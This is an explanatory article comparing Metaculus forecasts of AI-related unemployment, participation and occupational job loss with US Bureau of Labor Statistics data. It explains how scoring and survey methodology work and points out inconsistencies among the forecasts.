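# Metaculus forecasts of AI-driven unemployment and job displacement compared with US labor data

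## How Metaculus questions and US employment statistics work

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform where members of the public give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcomes are clear. Unlike traders in a betting market, they don't buy or sell anything. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Since 2018, its users have forecast the US unemployment rate, labor-force participation, total employment and the number of people in particular occupations. Some question writers wanted to know whether artificial intelligence would take people's jobs, and readers now use many of the other questions for the same purpose. The answers come mostly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the agency in the US Department of Labor that publishes the country's main employment figures.

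Comparing the forecasts with the labor data requires knowing how Metaculus combines many predictions into one number and scores it, and what BLS counts when it reports unemployment or a shrinking occupation.

### From a question to a score

One example is Metaculus' *Will the US unemployment rate in November 2025 be below the rate* (2025), a yes-or-no question that compares the rate with that of November 2024. It opened on 10 January 2025, and by 23 October 975 people had made forecasts, with a combined forecast of 15%. Forecasting was due to close on 30 November, with resolution planned for 20 December.

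Any registered user can propose a Metaculus question. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit the wording, especially the resolution criteria, which are the written rules for which source and value decide the outcome. Metaculus likens these rules to a legal contract. Administrators resolve the question according to the criteria, even where the background notes conflict with them. A question about the unemployment rate therefore resolves the same way whether the rate rose because of a recession, a tariff or software replacing workers.

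Each forecaster enters a probability, which stands unless they revise or withdraw it before the question closes. Metaculus combines the standing forecasts into the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In Metaculus's example, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. When Cedar joins at 20%, the median drops to 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%, although neither Alex nor Cedar has changed their forecast. Using a median also limits the effect of extreme forecasts. If Cedar had said 1%, the median of all three would still have been 60%. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not anchor later ones, and it excludes bots from the Community Prediction by default.

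The economics blog Calculated Risk (2026), in *Question #3 for 2026*, put unemployment at 4.6% in November 2025, up from 4.2% a year before. The answer to the Metaculus question was therefore No, which the crowd had considered more likely.

Metaculus administrators can resolve a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because an expected data source is no longer available. They can annul a question when the facts are clear but an assumption behind it has failed. Nobody receives a score in either case. Metaculus also routinely annuls forecasts on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if some other event occurs, when that event does not occur.

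For everything else there is the Baseline score, which measures accuracy against a forecaster who treats all outcomes as equally likely. Let p be the probability that someone gave to what actually happened. The general recipe in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* is to take the logarithm of p, subtract the logarithm of the know-nothing forecaster's probability, divide by a scale and multiply by 100. On a yes/no question the know-nothing probability is 0.5. A perfect forecast has to earn 100, which fixes the scale at ln 1 − ln 0.5, or ln 2. This gives

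Baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2 = 100 × (1 + log₂ p).

For p = 0.99, log₂ p is −0.0145 and the score is 98.6. For p = 0.2, log₂ p is −2.32 and the score is −132. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* likewise lists +99 for a forecaster who said 99% and was right, and −132 for one who said 80% and was wrong. A wrong 99% forecast scores −564. Forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect +28 by saying 80%, +21 by saying 90%, and −34 by saying 99%. On the November question, a forecast of 15% put 85% on No and was worth about +77 for as long as it stood.

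Metaculus averages scores over the whole life of a question, so each forecast counts in proportion to how long it stood. In its five-day example, the event happens, and a forecaster scores 0 on day one for having no forecast, −32 on day two for a forecast of 40%, +49 on each of days three and four for 70%, and +68 on day five for 80%. The final score is the average, +27. The score on a year-long question likewise combines forecasts from eleven months out with forecasts from the final week, so readers can't tell from it how early the crowd saw the outcome coming.

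On numeric questions, forecasters spread their probability over a range of values, and the Baseline score compares their forecast with an even spread over that range. One month in Metaculus' *What will the seasonally adjusted U-3 unemployment rate be* had only 12 forecasters, a median of 3.63% and a result of 3.5%, for a community Baseline score of 41.4. That is higher than the median score of +14 that Metaculus reported for numeric questions in November 2023. But the range ran from 2% to 7%, and unemployment seldom moves far in a month. Anyone who had repeated the previous month's figure, with modest error bars, would also have beaten an even spread, so a positive Baseline score is easy to get on a slow-moving statistic.

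### What BLS counts as unemployment

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, usually called the household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* describes a monthly sample of about 60,000 eligible households, or about 110,000 people. Census Bureau staff ask what each person aged 16 or over did during a reference week, normally the one containing the 12th. Each household is in the sample for four months, out for eight and back in for four more, so three-quarters of the sample carries over from one month to the next. The survey excludes people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, and active-duty members of the armed forces.

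A computer program classifies people as employed, unemployed or outside the labor force based on their answers to interviewers, who never ask them whether they are unemployed. Anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the week counts as employed. People count as unemployed if they had no job, were available for work and had made at least one active effort to find it in the past four weeks, such as sending an application. Reading job advertisements is not an active effort. People awaiting recall from a temporary layoff count as unemployed even if they have not searched. Everyone else is outside the labor force, including people who want a job but have given up looking.

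Three measures follow, as defined in Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*:

- The unemployment rate (U-3) is the unemployed divided by the labor force, meaning the employed and the unemployed together.
- The labor-force participation rate is the labor force divided by the population aged 16 and over that the survey covers.
- The employment–population ratio is the employed divided by that same population.

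Since the employed are the part of the labor force that is not unemployed, the three are tied together:

employment–population ratio = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate).

With participation at 62.5% and unemployment at 4.5%, the employment-population ratio is 0.625 × 0.955 = 0.597, or 59.7%. Counting people makes it easier to see what can go wrong. In a town of 16,000 adults with the same rates, 10,000 are in the labor force and 450 of those are unemployed. The second row of the table shows what happens if employers cut 100 jobs and the people who held them start looking for work, while another 100 who had been looking for months give up. In the third row, nobody loses a job and 100 people stop looking.

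| | Employed | Unemployed | Participation | Unemployment rate | Employment–population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9,550 | 450 | 62.5% | 4.5% | 59.7% |
| 100 jobs lost, 100 searchers give up | 9,450 | 450 | 61.9% | 4.5% | 59.1% |
| 100 searchers give up | 9,550 | 350 | 61.9% | 3.5% | 59.7% |

The town in the second row has lost 100 jobs, but its unemployment rate is unchanged to the published decimal. In the third row, the unemployment rate falls by a full percentage point even though no one is hired. If AI pushed older office workers into early retirement or persuaded new graduates to stay in school, a question on the unemployment rate could resolve as if AI had had no effect. The employment–population ratio would reflect the lost employment, but it also falls when a population ages and more people retire in the ordinary way. BLS also publishes broader measures, from U-4,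 which adds discouraged workers to the unemployed, to U-6, which also includes people who work part-time but want full-time work, but headlines and most forecasts use U-3.

The unemployment rate is also subject to sampling error. In September 2025, it had to change by 0.21 percentage points in a month for BLS to call the change statistically significant at the 90% level. When two forecasters differ by a tenth of a point, the better score may be due to chance.

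### The missing month

The federal government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 halted the household survey. October data were not collected during the shutdown or afterwards, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, so no official unemployment rate, participation rate or employment–population ratio exists for that month. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this was the first time the Labor Department had failed to publish a monthly unemployment rate.

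The November data were also affected. Interviewers had twice the usual number of first-time households to visit, and the response rate fell to 64.0%, the lowest in the series, compared with an average of 68.4% over the previous twelve months. The change in unemployment needed for statistical significance rose to 0.26 points, partly because BLS had to measure the change over two months. The November 2025 question above therefore resolved on one of the less reliable readings in recent years, though a gap of 0.4 points left some margin.

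The 2025 annual average covers eleven months and is not strictly comparable with other years, and BLS will not produce a household-survey estimate for the fourth quarter. A question that depended on the October figure has no official number to resolve it. Metaculus keeps its Ambiguous and Annulled outcomes for cases like this.

### Counting jobs by occupation

The household survey is too small to track most single occupations closely, so forecasters and researchers use Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a BLS survey of employers with estimates for about 830 occupations. Each set of estimates refers to May, and BLS usually publishes it in late March or early April of the following year. It published the May 2024 data in *Occupational Employment and Wages Summary* (2025) on 2 April 2025. The shutdown delayed the May 2025 data, which BLS published in *Occupational Employment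 and Wages* (2026) on 15 May 2026, when the figures were already a year old.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sends its Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey to between 186,000 and 189,000 workplaces every May and November. It combines six of these panels to get a sample of about 1.1 million, so the May 2025 estimates include answers from as far back as November 2022. The survey excludes the self-employed, so its estimates would not show a freelance illustrator losing every client.

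The Bureau of Labor Statistics writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the survey that it "does not encourage the use of OEWS data for time-series analysis". Occupation definitions change (data scientists had no separate figure before May 2021), and the estimation method changed that same year. The survey also always pools its data, so a sudden change shows up only gradually.

As a simplified example, suppose an occupation's employment holds steady through November 2026, falls 30% before May 2027 and then stays at the new level. If all six panels count equally, the May 2027 estimate includes one panel from after the loss and shows a 5% fall. The May 2028 estimate includes three such panels and shows a 15% fall, and the May 2029 estimate includes five and shows 25%. The full 30% first appears in the May 2030 estimate, which would normally be published in spring 2031.

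The lag depends on how jobs disappear. BLS scales its estimates to recent employment counts, so the figures reflect the decline fairly soon when a whole industry shrinks. But it assumes that the mix of occupations within an industry changes slowly. If publishers keep their headcount but employ fewer copywriters and more salespeople, the old mix can remain in the data for up to three years. This is a weakness for measuring AI displacement, since AI could plausibly reduce some occupations within firms that otherwise carry on as before.

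Forecasters who know all this should predict the statistic, including its lag, because they will score better that way. Someone who correctly foresaw the 30% collapse and entered 30% for May 2027 would score badly. A mild forecast for a near date is therefore weak evidence that forecasters expect mild events.

### The Labor Hub

In April 2026, Metaculus brought its work on this subject together in a tournament of 93 questions and, on 20 April, launched the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (the Labor Hub) to display the results. The questions cover total employment, employment by occupation, wages, hours, new graduates and the use of AI at work, mostly for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Anyone can register and forecast. Five paid Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records on at least 75 scored questions, also take part and must explain their reasoning. More than thirty outside people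 gave advice, including staff of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the AI evaluator METR and the OECD, though Metaculus notes that naming them implies no endorsement of the forecasts. The occupation questions resolve on OEWS data. If BLS redraws an occupation, Metaculus will map the new figures back to the 2025 categories, but this doesn't remove the overlap that comes from pooling six survey panels in each estimate. The May 2025 and May 2027 estimates will share two panels, so on the shortest horizon a third of the panels behind the later estimate will also be in the earlier one.

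## National forecasts against the 2023–2025 record

Only some of Metaculus's national employment questions have resolved, mostly those about small changes in the unemployment rate. The table compares its dated forecasts with BLS figures. Percentages in the second column are probabilities for yes-or-no questions and medians for the rest. Each forecaster count comes from the latest reading that included one.

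| Question | Forecasts and when they stood | Forecasters | BLS outcome or latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average unemployment, 2024 | 4.04% (Dec 2024) | 19 on the whole series | 4.0% |
| Average unemployment, 2025 | 4.21% (Dec 2024), 4.35% (Sept 2025), 4.3% (Nov 2025) | 19 on the whole series | 4.3%, from eleven months |
| Average unemployment, 2022–2024 | 3.84% (Oct 2024), 3.79% (final) | 41 | 3.769% |
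| Unemployment lower in Nov 2025 than in Nov 2024 | 27% (Sept 2025), 15% (23 Oct), 12% (Nov) | 976 | No: 4.6% against 4.2% |
| Average unemployment, 2027 | 6.16% (Nov 2024), 6.19% (Feb 2026) | 14 | Open; 4.0% in Nov 2026 |
| Unemployment reaches 10% before 2031 | 39% (Oct 2024), 55% (Nov 2025), 50% (June 2026) | 59 | Open; 4.0% in Nov 2026 |
| Employment–population ratio below 51.3% in 2024 | 0.1% (Dec 2024) | 36 on the whole series | No: average of 60.1% |
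| The same in 2026 | 3% (Dec 2024), 1.9% (Oct 2025), 1% (Nov 2025), 0.5% (June 2026) | 49 on the whole series | Open; 59.3% in Oct 2026 |
| The same in 2030 | 15% (Dec 2024), 8% (Oct 2025), 4% (Nov 2025), 5% (June 2026) | 49 on the whole series | Open |
| Ratio below 50% before 2027 | 0.3% (Oct 2025), 0.2% (June 2026) | 110 | Open; 59.3% in Oct 2026 |
| Ratio below 30% before 2030 | 1% (Nov 2025), 1% (June 2026) | 36 | Open |
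| Participation lower in 2023 than in 2018 | 99% (final) | 157 | Yes |
| Participation, Oct 2030 | 59.7% (Jan 2025), 58.1% (June 2026), 58.7% (Aug 2026) | 44 | Open; 61.8% in Nov 2026 |
| Participation, Jan 2035 | 52.9% (March 2025), 55.6% (July 2025), 50.1% (June 2026) | 9 | Open; BLS projects 61.1% for 2034 |
| Labor Hub: employment in 2027 relative to 2025 | −0.78% (5 June 2026), 0% (5 Dec 2026) | 46 | Open |
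| Labor Hub: the same for 2030 | −0.84% (5 June 2026), −0.94% (5 Dec 2026) | 42 | Open |
| Labor Hub: the same for 2035 | −2.02% (5 June 2026), −2.24% (5 Dec 2026) | 61 | Open |

### Ordinary changes in unemployment

The Metaculus question *What will be the seasonally adjusted annual average U-3 unemployment rate* has a separate part for each year. The 2023 part resolved at 3.6%. In December 2024, the median forecast for 2024 was 4.04%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put the final average at 4.0%. This required little forecasting, since BLS had already published at least ten of the twelve monthly rates. Even so, forecasters left a 25% chance of an average above 4.29%, which would have required unemployment to jump almost immediately by at least 1.5 percentage points.

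The 2025 part is a better test. In December 2024 its median was 4.21%, with the middle half of the probability between 3.67% and 4.74%. Over the eleven months it surveyed in 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted an average of 7.314 million unemployed people in a labor force of 170.807 million, or 4.28%. The crowd's median was therefore 0.07 percentage points too low. But unemployment had been 4.2% in November 2024, so a forecast of no change would have been about as accurate.

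Federal Reserve officials projected unemployment at around the same time, but for the fourth-quarter average rather than the whole year. *Question #3 for 2025* (Calculated Risk, 2025) reports that they expected 4.2% to 4.5% in late 2025. BLS has no fourth-quarter estimate because of the shutdown, but it first reported 4.6% for November and, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), 4.4% for December. These average 4.5%, the top of the officials' range. By June 2025, the officials' median projection was also 4.5% (St. Louis Fed, 2025). The forecasts that Metaculus users and the Fed made at the end of 2024 were both slightly low, and their different targets make it hard to say which was more accurate.

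The officials had also done well the year before. Calculated Risk (2024) gave their range for late 2024 as 4.0% to 4.2%, but guessed that unemployment would stay in the mid-to-high 3% range. Unemployment was 4.2% that November. For late 2026, the officials look too pessimistic. Their median projection in March was 4.4% (St. Louis Fed, *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate, Median*, 2026), but the rate was 4.1% in October and 4.0% in November.

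The question of whether the unemployment rate would be lower in November 2025 than in November 2024 drew by far the most forecasters. Their estimated probability fell from 27% in mid-September to 12% in November, and the question resolved No.

When fewer people forecast a question, outdated predictions can persist. *What will be the average unemployment in the US* (fldnflncs, 2022) covered January 2022 to December 2024. The final Community Prediction of 3.79% was close to the result of 3.769%, but most of the data was public by then. In October 2024 the median was still 3.84%, which would have required unemployment of close to 5% for the last few months of the year. The actual rate was a little above 4%. That same month, the 12 forecasters on pedroacosta's *Will the US unemployment rate exceed 5% before 2025?* gave only a 10% chance of unemployment exceeding 5%. Many of the 41 forecasters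 on the first question had probably not updated their predictions.

### Large disruption

Other questions cover much bigger changes. The most extreme is Metaculus' *When will the US labor force participation rate fall below 10%?*. In June 2026 its median date was March 2072, with a quarter of the probability before August 2043 and another quarter after 2197. Three years of data can barely test a forecast with such a wide range.

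Metaculus' *Will the US employment-population ratio fall below the COVID-19 low* is more useful because it covers single years. The low was 51.3%, and the title includes the words "due to AI or otherwise". With participation at 62.5%, the unemployment rate u that would produce that ratio follows from the identity that ties the three measures together:

0.513 = 0.625 × (1 − u), so u = 1 − 0.513/0.625 = 0.179.

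That is nearly 18% unemployment. If people also left the labor force, less would do: at 58.7% participation, about 12.6%.

The 2023 and 2024 parts both resolved No, and the 2023 forecast earned a Baseline score of 99.1 out of a possible 100. These results prove very little, because a No barely separates one low forecast from another. If one forecaster gives such an event a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, a No earns them scores of 98.6 and 92.6. It favors the first forecaster by only 0.99 to 0.95, a ratio of 1.04. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 73 independent questions of this kind, all resolving No, and Metaculus has only two, which cover neighboring years.

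The forecasts for 2030 can't be scored yet. On Metaculus, the chance of a ratio below 51.3% was 15% in December 2024, 8% in late October 2025, 4% in November 2025 and 5% by June 2026. The fall from 8% to 4% took only weeks, and the number of forecasters was 45 both times.

More people have forecast on *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 50% before 2027?* (will_aldred, 2024). They gave it a 0.3% chance in late October 2025 and 0.2% in June 2026. The ratio was 59.3% in October 2026, so the question will almost certainly resolve No, and that result will be as uninformative as the others. *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 30% before 2030?* (Metaculus, 2024) stood at 1% in November 2025. At 62.5% labor force participation, a 30% ratio would mean 52% unemployment.

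These low probabilities partly reflect timing. In late October 2025, the median forecast from 27 Metaculus forecasters was that the ratio would be 41.2% five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. So some of the same community expected employment to collapse eventually if AGI arrived, but thought this was unlikely to happen this decade.

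Forecasters were much more worried about ordinary mass unemployment. *Will the US unemployment rate reach 10% before 2031?* (txmerritt, 2023) concerns a level that BLS has recorded in three episodes since its monthly series began in 1948: 1982–83, October 2009, and the spring and summer of 2020. At that historical rate, the chance of another episode between mid-2026 and the end of 2030 would be about one in six. Forecasters put the chance of reaching 10% before 2031 at 39% in October 2024, 55% in November 2025 and 50% in June 2026. An earlier question about 10% unemployment before 2023 resolved Yes after the pandemic hit, which shows that causes other than AI can push unemployment that high.

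The Fed's March 2026 median projections put unemployment at 4.3% in late 2027 and 4.2% in late 2028. They don't strictly contradict a 50% chance of unemployment reaching 10% within five years, because a median for one quarter doesn't show how high unemployment could go in bad cases, and a single month at 10% would resolve the Metaculus question Yes. Still, it is hard to hold both views, since a 50% chance of 10% unemployment implies a much riskier economy than the Fed projects.

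### Participation

One long-range participation question, Metaculus' *Will the USA's Labor Force Participation Rate be lower in 2023* (2018), opened in December 2018 and resolved Yes in January 2024. The final forecast was 99%, but the Baseline score over the whole time the question was open was 52.4, about the same as for a constant forecast of 72%.

That Yes resolution had little to do with the trend in 2018. Labor force participation rose from 63.0% in December 2018 to 63.3% a year later, according to Calculated Risk. It then dropped to 61.5% in December 2020 and had recovered only to 62.5% by December 2023. Without the pandemic, the answer might well have been No. Forecasters who said Yes in 2018 because they expected automation to push people out of work still earned points for it.

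Aging matters more over a longer period. Calculated Risk's *Question 4 for 2026* (2025) attributes much of the decline in labor force participation since 2000 to demographics and long-term trends, which the BLS projection of 61.1% for 2034 also reflects. Metaculus users expect a steeper fall. In August 2026, when participation was 61.6%, the median forecast for October 2030 in Metaculus' *What will be the labor force participation rate* was 58.7%, a drop of almost three points in little more than four years.

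Other forecasters did not share this view. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but only a small decline in labor force participation, consistent with demographic change.

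The October 2030 participation forecast also conflicts with Metaculus's own question on the employment–population ratio. In August 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance that participation would be below 50.9%. Everyone with a job is in the labor force, so the employment–population ratio can't exceed the participation rate, and participation below 50.9% would mean a ratio below 51.3%. The chance of a ratio below 51.3% should therefore be at least 25%, but forecasters had put it at 5% two months earlier.

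At least one of the two forecasts is badly wrong, more likely the one for participation. That question dates from 2019, and its spread has been strange at both the high and low ends. In January 2025, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that participation would be above 65.5%, which is higher than in any December from 2010 to 2023. Some forecasters seem to have entered wide distributions without paying much attention to what the extremes implied.

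### Very small crowds

With fewer than 20 forecasters, the median can move a long way for reasons unrelated to news. The Metaculus median for participation in January 2035 was 52.9% from seven people in March 2025, 55.6% from eight in July, and 50.1% from nine in June 2026, when the middle half of the probability ran from 38.9% to 58.8%. The latest drop could be due to one newcomer or a couple of revisions, rather than to AI progress making forecasters much gloomier.

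Forecasts of unemployment in 2027 have a similar problem. The median in Metaculus' *What will be the annual US unemployment rate in 2027?* (2022) was 6.16% in November 2024, from 14 people. *AI Employment Futures* (2026), a scenario website, recorded 6.19% in February 2026. But in December 2024 the annual series had medians of 4.27%, 4.75% and 5.68% for its years after 2025, all below the stand-alone 2027 forecast.

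A gap like this is unsurprising with so few forecasters, but the small numbers don't explain its direction, since a few odd forecasts could pull a median down as easily as up. The questions' ranges may be part of the reason. The range for the 2027 question extends to 25%, while the range for the annual series stops at 12%, so someone entering a wide forecast would put more weight on very high unemployment in the 2027 question. That question also opened in July 2022, and its median barely moved in the fifteen months to February 2026, which is consistent with forecasters who rarely returned to update their forecasts.

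The two forecasts also differ less than their medians suggest. The middle half of the 2027 forecast, which had a median of 6.16%, ran from 4.2% to 8.11%. For the annual series, which had a median of 5.68%, it ran from 4.12% to 7.93%. Both crowds were very unsure, and neither median is much evidence of what well-informed people expected. Judging by conditions in November 2026, 6.16% looks too high. The number of unemployed people would have to average about 3.7 million more in 2027 than in that month.

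### The Labor Hub and the latest figures

The Labor Hub's questions have somewhat more forecasters and clearer targets. When the Hub launched in April 2026, Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gave an expected fall in total employment of around 3% by 2035, compared with growth of about 3% in BLS projections. The Metaculus median for 2035 was a fall of 2.02% on 5 June, from 37 forecasters, and a fall of 2.24% on 5 December, from 61.

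These forecasts are far milder than those on the old participation question. At the October 2026 adult population of 275.7 million, participation of 50.1% would mean a labor force of about 138 million. Even if everyone in it had a job, employment would be 15% below its 2025 average of 163.5 million. Population growth would narrow the gap but not close it. The 37 recent forecasts are better evidence than the nine on the participation question, some of which may be years old.

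The Hub's median forecasts are very uncertain, however. On 5 December, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast for 2035 employment ran from a fall of 11.34% to a rise of 4.54%, so the forecast gave a 25% chance of losing more than 18 million jobs. For 2027, the middle half was only −2.31% to +1.82%, and the median had risen from −0.78% in June to zero. That revision was sensible, because employment in the household survey was 163.6 million in October 2026, almost exactly the 2025 average.

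The median forecast for long-term unemployment, which BLS usually defines as 27 weeks or more without work, rose slightly for 2030, from 2.66% in June to 2.78% in December. For 2035, it fell from 4.81% to 3.92% while the number of forecasters grew from 29 to 50. The medians alone don't show whether existing forecasters became more hopeful about the 2030s or new forecasters were more hopeful from the start.

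The newest jobs report, for November 2026, is hard to interpret. Payrolls fell by 6,000, though economists had expected them to grow by 86,000, and unemployment dropped to 4.0%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force had shrunk by 178,000 in a month and by 1 million over the year. Economist Carl Weinberg, quoted by Rainey, called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want work already have it. Economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

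The employment–population ratio was 59.3% in October 2026, down from an average of 59.7% in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Participation was 61.8%, compared with 62.5% a year earlier. This 0.7-point drop is half the decline BLS had projected between 2025 and 2034, though some of it may come from BLS's January update to its population estimates. Anyone following only the unemployment questions would have thought the labor market was improving.

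## Forecasts for occupations and new graduates

A few occupations can lose many jobs even when the national total is steady. Metaculus has several questions on occupations, and the first due to resolve is *How many people will work in these AI-automatable jobs in the US* (2024). It opened in March 2024 and closed on 1 June 2025 with 12 forecasters. Their median forecast for May 2025 was 348,000 people, with an interquartile range of 305,000 to 390,000. Metaculus planned to resolve the question on 1 May 2026, two weeks before the delayed BLS counts for May 2025 came out.

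The occupations meant by "these AI-automatable jobs" are not established, so there is no OEWS total to compare with the forecast and no way to tell whether the outcome fell inside the range. The list must be small, because figures in Gizmodo's *American Jobs With AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* imply about 2.6 million customer service representatives in May 2025, more than seven times the forecast for the whole list.

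The forecast also hardly changed. In February 2025, the Metaculus median was 347,000, based on 11 forecasters. That April, BLS published the May 2024 counts, the best evidence forecasters would get before the question closed, but the final median was only about 400 higher than in February. Either the new counts matched forecasters' expectations, or most forecasters did not return to the question.

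### Occupations in the Labor Hub

The Labor Hub has more forecasters and forecasts employment in 15 occupations or groups of occupations relative to 2025 levels. The table gives Metaculus forecasts for nine of them on 5 December 2026.

| Occupation | 2030 median | 2030 middle half | 2035 median | 2035 middle half | Forecasters, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −6.65% | −21.86% to +5.30% | −10.41% | −31.77% to +4.86% | 61 |
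| Financial specialists | −3.26% | −14.29% to +4.11% | −9.66% | −26.79% to +3.62% | 48 |
| Services sales representatives | −2.26% | −14.94% to +6.79% | −8.79% | −27.21% to +3.10% | 45 |
| Designers | −4.90% | −14.96% to +5.06% | −7.88% | −25.74% to +6.15% | 50 |
| Laborers and movers | −1.82% | −11.42% to +5.61% | −6.51% | −22.61% to +6.50% | 49 |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −0.50% | −8.81% to +7.08% | −5.17% | −19.04% to +7.75% | 53 |
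| K-12 teachers | −0.86% | −8.72% to +5.39% | −3.27% | −13.08% to +4.27% | 48 |
| Restaurant servers | +0.95% | −7.54% to +11.27% | −1.75% | −14.39% to +11.56% | 52 |
| Registered nurses | +7.68% | +0.31% to +17.91% | +11.79% | +1.36% to +28.66% | 56 |

Registered nursing is the only one of the 15 occupations for which the middle 50% of the forecast distribution excludes zero change in employment. For the others, the crowd gives growth and decline each at least a 25% chance. Even for software developers, it puts the chance of more jobs in 2035 than in 2025 between 25% and 50%.

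By contrast, BLS projects 10.2% growth in developer jobs from 2025 to 2035, according to WageDex's *Software Developers*, compared with 3.5% for all occupations. Office Blues' *Software Developers* gives the May 2025 OEWS count as 1,687,890, so the Metaculus median implies a loss of about 176,000 jobs. BLS projects a gain of about 175,000. The Metaculus and BLS forecasts differ by less than six percentage points for total employment but by more than 20 for developers, and the BLS figure for developers is above the middle half of Metaculus forecasts.

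For other occupations, the likely changes are modest in percentage terms but involve many jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 3.05 million financial specialists and 3.4 million registered nurses in May 2025. If the Labor Hub uses the same occupational categories as the BLS, its median forecasts for 2035 imply about 295,000 fewer financial specialists and 400,000 more nurses.

In their comments, forecasters consider more than what AI can do. One, quoted by Metaculus, expects developers to lose jobs first partly because they have "virtually no chance of legal protections". Another expects lawyers' political influence to protect them, and a third attributes the growing demand for nurses to an aging population.

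These forecasts also differ from estimates of AI exposure. Teachers have high exposure scores, but Metaculus reports that forecasters expect parents and schools to want a human in the classroom. Warehouse workers have low scores because their work is physical, but forecasters expect robots to take over more of it by 2035. By December, the median forecast for laborers and movers was lower than the one for lawyers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that exposure does not imply job loss.

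Even obsolete jobs take time to disappear. Patrick Molgaard, a Metaculus Pro Forecaster quoted in Metaculus's launch summary, points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to fall by half, from 2010 to 2015. The crowd gives a 25% chance that the number of developer jobs will fall by more than about 22% by 2030. A 22% drop would be a little under half as large as the decline in photographic process workers, over the same length of time.

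### The drop since launch

At launch in April 2026, Metaculus reported that the "most AI-exposed occupations" would shrink by 17.2% by 2035. That label is misleading because the figure is a simple average of the medians for the three occupations with the weakest forecasts, regardless of their AI exposure: software developers, financial specialists and services sales representatives. The average for the same three occupations was −6.3% on 5 June and −9.6% on 5 December.

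This shift does not show that individual forecasters changed their minds, because the group of forecasters also changed. In June, Metaculus had 42 forecasters for developers and 28 for each of the other two occupations. By December it had 61 for developers, 48 for financial specialists and 45 for the third occupation, so at least 20 of the 48 people forecasting financial specialists had joined since June. It is unclear how many people contributed to the April figure or how many of them remain in the group.

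The way Metaculus picks the three occupations may also have exaggerated the first number. With few forecasters, some medians will be too low by chance, and choosing the three lowest of 15 tends to select those. This bias shrinks as more people forecast. In June the rule would have picked lawyers instead of financial specialists, giving an average of −8.3%.

Between June and December, the median forecast for developers fell from −8.11% to −10.41%. The 75th percentile fell much further, from +25.3% to +4.86%, while the 25th percentile rose slightly, so the main change was that forecasters mostly stopped expecting a boom. The 2035 forecast for restaurant servers fell from +8.23% to −1.75% as the number of forecasters rose from 31 to 52, and it's hard to think of any news about restaurants that would explain a ten-point fall.

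### Unemployment among new graduates

OEWS counts don't separate young workers from older ones, but Metaculus has other questions about recent college graduates. The most alarming forecast is for *Will the unemployment rate for recent college graduates in the United States* (2025), on whether that rate will be 20% or more for three months before 2030. In August 2025, 44 forecasters gave this a 33% chance. The research site AIMultiple recorded 31% in July 2026.

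The Labor Hub's forecasts are much milder. On 5 December 2026, the Metaculus median forecasts for new graduates' unemployment were 7.9% in 2027, 9.47% in 2030 and 10.52% in 2035. These compare with about 6% in 2025, the only observed rate Metaculus gave when the hub launched. At launch, the forecast for 2035 was 12%.

To see whether the two can both be right, it's best to compare readings from about the same time. On 5 June 2026 the Metaculus median for 2030 was 10.14%, with a 25% chance of more than 13.3%. If the upper half of that forecast has the shape of a normal curve, one standard deviation is

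(13.3 − 10.14) / 0.674 = 4.7 points,

and 20% lies 2.1 standard deviations above the median. That makes the chance of 20% or more in 2030 about 2%. Real forecasts often have fatter tails than a normal curve, but even 5% would be far from 31%. By December the forecast for 2030 was lower and narrower, so the gap had probably grown.

Timing could explain some of the difference. Any three months before 2030 would count for the older question, while the Labor Hub's forecast is for 2030 itself. Graduate unemployment could rise sharply in 2028 and fall back within two years, much as general unemployment did in 2020. But short crises like that would have to account for nearly all of the 31%, which seems far too much.

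The two questions may also use different data. One title refers to "recent college graduates" and the other to "new graduates", and neither names a series or an age range. Monthly figures for a narrow age group, without seasonal adjustment, would be noisy and might jump each summer when a new class starts looking for work. They could therefore reach 20% more easily than an annual average for people in their twenties. Unless the series differ a lot, the forecasts are incompatible. The 31% fits better with the 50% chance that Metaculus users gave in June 2026 to general unemployment reaching 10% before 2031. Both of these forecasts come from older questions with few forecasters, and both are much more pessimistic than the Labor Hub's.

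The Labor Hub's forecasters also expect many graduates to be underemployed, which usually means working in jobs that don't normally require a degree. The December median forecasts for the share of graduates who are underemployed were 45.25% in 2027, 47.73% in 2030 and 55.78% in 2035.

### What has happened in exposed occupations

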